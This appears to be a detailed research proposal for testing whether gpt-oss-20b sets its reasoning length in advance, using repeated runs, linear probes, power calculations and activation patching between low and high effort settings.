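The model gpt-oss-20b is suitable for this experiment. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* page, it has 21 billion parameters (3.6 billion active), three effort settings and a fully visible chain of thought. Most open-weight alternatives are too large for a small group to run. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, six of which have an effort setting. Apart from the two gpt-oss models, the smallest of the six has 284 billion parameters.

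A model with only an on/off switch for thinking would be a poor substitute, because it can still write at length with thinking off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens on the 2024 AIME problems with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with it on.

Counting the thinking tokens takes care because models mark their reasoning differently. The gpt-oss models write it in a separate "analysis" channel, while many other models put it between think tags. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) warns that a program written for one format misreads the other without raising an error.

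### Choosing the problems

The group needs easy problems that the model thinks about for a long time and hard problems that it thinks about briefly, because otherwise the group couldn't tell a signal for difficulty from a signal for length. Results for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort in *Scout Before You Route* suggest where to find such problems. The lengths in the table are the average cost of an answer divided by the model's price of $0.13 per million output tokens. They are slightly too high because the cost includes reading the prompt.

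| Dataset | Correct answers | Approximate output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 88% | 9,100 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 35% | 9,300 |
| MMLU-Pro | 69% | 1,400 |
| SuperGPQA | 36% | 1,800 |

The model solves most AIME problems but writes about five times as much on them as on SuperGPQA questions, which it usually gets wrong. However, these datasets differ in subject and wording, so the experiment also needs similar questions among which the harder ones don't reliably get longer responses.

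The main set would have 900 questions in 45 families of 20. Each family would cover one topic from one source, such as AMC questions on probability or SuperGPQA questions on organic chemistry. About half the questions would come from the AMC questions that Lugoloobi and colleagues used, and the difficulty of those for students is known.

The group would first run a larger pool of questions four times each at medium effort. From these it would choose questions so that, within each family, thinking length and the model's success rate are almost uncorrelated. It should then discard the pilot runs, because a question chosen for its unusually long pilot runs will tend to have shorter runs next time.

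The group would take another 200 questions from the Parity and Cycle generators described in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* and analyse them separately. For Cycle, the group would fix the number of connections and vary the distance between the two points, so that prompt length doesn't indicate the distance. If the activations still predicted thinking length, that would point to a budget rather than a forecast. For Parity, prompt length is enough to predict thinking length, so if the probe did better than the text predictors, those predictors would be too weak to serve as controls.

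### Sixteen runs per question

The model would answer each question 16 times at each effort setting, with a temperature of 0.7. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* ran gpt-oss at a temperature of zero, which would make repeated runs pointless.

The prediction target is the natural logarithm of the mean thinking length over the 16 runs. On a log scale, a rise from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens counts the same as one from 10,000 to 20,000, so a few questions with very long thinking can't dominate the result.

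The cap should be high enough that fewer than 1 per cent of high-effort runs reach it. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) let gpt-oss-120b fill its context window of 131,072 tokens, which would also be a safe cap here. The group should keep the runs that hit the cap and repeat the analysis with the median, which is less sensitive to them.

The runs also show the highest correlation with output length that a prediction from the prompt could reach. In Milios and Pal's data, between 71 and 99 per cent of the variance in a reasoning model's log output length lies between problems. Even at 71 per cent, the limit would be 0.99 for lengths averaged over 16 runs, so a low correlation would be due to the predictor, not random variation.

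The whole set would take 52,800 runs. If the average output is 1,000 tokens at low effort, 5,000 at medium and 15,000 at high, the runs would produce about 370 million tokens and cost roughly $50 at Milios and Pal's price. Recording activations requires running the model locally, but each prompt needs only one pass.

### What the model's own activations add

The group would fit four predictors of thinking length at medium effort:

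- **Text:** word frequencies, the length of the question, and counts of numbers and symbols.
- **Difficulty:** the model's success rate over its 16 runs, plus the students' score for AMC questions.
- **Another model's activations:** a linear probe on Qwen3.8-27B, which is larger than gpt-oss-20b, so the comparison doesn't favour gpt-oss through size.
- **The model's own activations:** the same kind of probe on gpt-oss-20b.

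The group could fit the probes as Lugoloobi and colleagues did, by trying every layer, several positions at the end of the prompt, and penalties from 0.001 to 10,000 on large weights. Their probes were sensitive to position. In gpt-oss, the prompt ends with a marker that closes the user's message, a marker that opens a new one, and the word "assistant", which is the last token.

The families would be divided into five groups of nine. Each predictor would be fitted on four groups and tested on the fifth, in rotation, so that it is always tested on families that were not used to fit it. The layer, position and penalty must also be chosen using only the four training groups.

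The main result is a partial correlation. The group would regress thinking length on the first three predictions and on family, do the same for the prediction from the model's own activations, and correlate the two sets of residuals. A positive correlation would mean that the model's own activations predict differences in thinking length between similar questions, beyond what text, difficulty and the other model predict.

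This could happen simply because gpt-oss represents problems better than Qwen does. To check, the group should also record Qwen's thinking lengths and predict them from both models' activations. If gpt-oss's activations predict both models' lengths better, they are a better description of the problems. If each model has a private length signal, its own activations should predict its lengths better than the other model's activations do.

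### How many questions the study needs

For a correlation *r*, the usual sample-size formula first applies Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. For a leftover correlation of 0.1, z is 0.1003 and *n* is about 780. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take fewer than 200 questions, and detecting one of 0.05 would take more than 3,100.

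A leftover correlation of 0.1 is small, accounting for 1 per cent of the variance that the other predictors leave unexplained. The study should still be able to detect one this small, because much of any real plan would probably depend on difficulty, whose effect the regression has already removed.

Random variation between runs slightly increases the number of questions needed. Suppose the true lengths left over after the regression have a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale, and repeated runs of one question have a standard deviation of 0.28, as for Qwen3-32B. With 16 runs per question, a true correlation of 0.1 would then appear as 0.098, and the study would need about 810 questions, compared with about 1,170 with one run per question. Adjusting for 45 families requires roughly 45 more questions, so 900 leaves a small margin.

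The same number makes a negative result useful, because an estimate of zero would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.07.

### The same questions at each effort setting

The group would then apply the medium-effort probe, without refitting, to the same questions at low and high effort. For each question, they would compare the predicted change in log length with the actual change.

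A probe could predict the average change from the effort word alone, so the test is whether it predicts which questions' thinking grows most. The growth should vary enough to test this. In Milios and Pal's data, going from low to medium effort about doubled the cost of gpt-oss-20b's answers on BigCodeBench but multiplied it by about 11 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

The growth may always be larger for some kinds of problem than for others, so the group should also predict it from text, difficulty and Qwen's activations, and again report the correlation that remains.

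The experiment should measure the change in length rather than assume it. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that effort settings don't behave as an ordered scale across eight models and four benchmarks. Higher effort often raised the overall success rate, but models also failed some tasks that they solved at lower effort.

### Patching high effort into a low-effort run

The last step is to test whether the model uses the signal. OpenAI's documentation for the gpt-oss prompt format puts the effort setting in the system message, before the user's question, so low-effort and high-effort prompts for the same question differ only in the effort word. If both words are one token long, which the group would need to check, the two prompts line up token by token.

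Attention only looks back, so the activations at the effort word can't contain anything about the question. If the model sets a length for this particular question, it must store it at a later position. Two patches separate the possibilities:

1. Keep the low-effort word, but replace the activations at every later prompt position with those from the high-effort run.
2. Use the high-effort word, but hold every later prompt position at its low-effort values.

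If the first patch lengthens the thinking, the model has stored information about effort at the later positions and uses it. If only the second patch does, the model uses the effort word itself while it reasons, much as most of Ma and Rui's models kept using the rhyming word.

In both cases the group would patch all layers while the model reads the prompt, then let it write without further patching. If the first patch works, the group can narrow it to the question, the closing markers or the last prompt token, and then to one layer at a time. A single layer may be enough, because in Gemma-3-27B Ma and Rui got the donor's rhyme 63 per cent of the time by patching the line break in one layer, almost as often as with all layers.

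Groups that edit the stored keys and values instead may need to append an extra token. The model stores each token's keys and values only after processing that token, so Belitsky and colleagues append a neutral token, such as a line break, to make sure the edit reaches the intended position. The unpatched runs would need the same extra token.

The first patch carries over everything that differs between the two runs, including any general instruction to be thorough. To isolate length, the group should repeat the patch with only the part of each activation that lies along a length direction. It would find this direction in each layer by subtracting the mean activation for questions with short thinking from the mean for questions with long thinking, comparing only questions from the same family with similar success rates.

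As controls, the group would then move the activations by the same distance along ten random directions and along a difficulty direction. To find the difficulty direction, the group would compare AMC questions that students find hard with easier ones that take the model equally long. If the difficulty direction overlaps with the length direction, the group should subtract the shared part.

Random directions aren't enough as a control. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) scored steering vectors on a scale where patching the target task's activations into all later layers counts as 1. In a Qwen model, the vector for the target task scored 0.54 and a random direction 0.18, but a vector for a different task scored 0.67. In a Llama model, the different task's vector had almost no effect. If the only control had been a random direction, the target task's vector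 would have looked specific to its task in both models.

The experiment needs two checks on its method. First, the system message can contain a date, and patching from a low-effort prompt with a different date should leave thinking length unchanged. Second, the group should test patching on a task where it should work. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* used patching to locate length information in prompts such as a request for a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". If patching in the activations from a 20-word request doesn't lengthen gpt-oss's sentence, a failure to change its thinking length would mean little.

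**The outcome.** The result for each question is the share of the gap between low and high effort that the patch closes:

share = (log patched − log low) / (log high − log low)

Here "low", "high" and "patched" are mean thinking lengths. If a question takes 1,500 tokens at low effort and 12,000 at high effort, and the patch raises the low-effort length to 3,000, the share is one third, because the patch produces one of the three doublings between low and high effort.

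About 100 questions with at least a threefold gap would be enough to detect an average change in length of about 6 per cent, assuming 16 runs per condition, the same run-to-run variation as above, and patch effects that vary by 0.2 across questions. The group should select the questions using one set of runs and measure the gap on another. It should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole questions rather than single runs, as Ma and Rui did with whole pairs of prompts.

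Finally, the group should ablate the length signal in ordinary medium-effort prompts by setting it to its average value.

### What each view predicts

The table adds one test that needs no further runs: whether the model checks for longer when it reaches its answer early.

| Test | Length set in advance | Probe reads the problem | Length settled while reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover correlation of the model's own activations | Positive, unless the plan depends only on difficulty | About zero | Zero or slightly positive |
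| Medium-effort probe on other effort settings | Predicts which questions grow most | Doesn't | Doesn't |
| Checking after an early answer | Longer | Either result | No longer than usual |
| Patching all later prompt positions | Closes much of the gap | Either result | Either result |
| Patching the length direction only | Lengthens thinking more than the controls do | No more than the controls | No more than the controls |
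| Removing the length signal | Lengths move towards the average | No change | No change |

The view that length is set in advance would be wrong for gpt-oss-20b if patching all the later prompt positions closed almost none of the gap, while patching the effort word alone closed most of it. The model would then store no effort-dependent length before it starts thinking. If the full patch worked but the length direction didn't, the model could still have a plan that this direction misses.

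The length-direction patch could refute the view that the probe reads the problem. The patch would have to lengthen the thinking more than the random and difficulty controls do, and removing the signal would have to move lengths towards the average. A positive leftover correlation alone wouldn't be enough, because a model's own activations may also encode which problems take that model longer.

**Length settled while reasoning.** The strong form of this view would fail if the patch along the length direction closed most of the gap and the model also kept to its total length, checking longer after early answers and less after late ones. If the effect were smaller, both a plan and events during reasoning could still affect length.

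Several results would fit more than one view. A high correlation between the probe's prediction and thinking length fits all three. If patching along the length direction had no effect, the second and third views would both remain possible. They may both be true, since one is about what the probe detects and the other is about what makes the model stop.

### Practical limits

An effort instruction changes the text of the prompt, and the group can't avoid this with gpt-oss. Comparing changes between questions removes the part of the effect they share, but the word "high" could still interact with the wording of a question. A finer scale would help, because a plan should then follow thinking length through many small steps. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a numerical effort setting, and raising it from 25 to 100 produces about 2.5 times as many output tokens. *Exstill* (2026) reports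 that the average answer on the 2026 AIME problems grows from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. But a model of that kind needs much more hardware.

Patched activations may also be unlike any that the model produces on its own. The first patch combines a low-effort word with high-effort activations, which never occur together in an ordinary prompt. The group should check the patched runs for repetition and lost accuracy. It should also give more weight to the length-direction patch if that patch works when it shifts activations no farther than they normally differ between questions.

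Outsiders can run only the behavioural steps on closed models: repeated runs, predictions from text or another model's activations, and comparisons of thinking length across effort settings. They also depend on the provider to report token counts and keep the model unchanged. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* had to leave out some planned runs after the DeepSeek model behind an API name changed. When the researchers repeated 20 earlier prompts with the same settings, the reasoning was four to five times shorter on every problem. Anyone testing a hosted model should mix the effort settings within each batch of runs and repeat a fixed set of prompts at the beginning and end.
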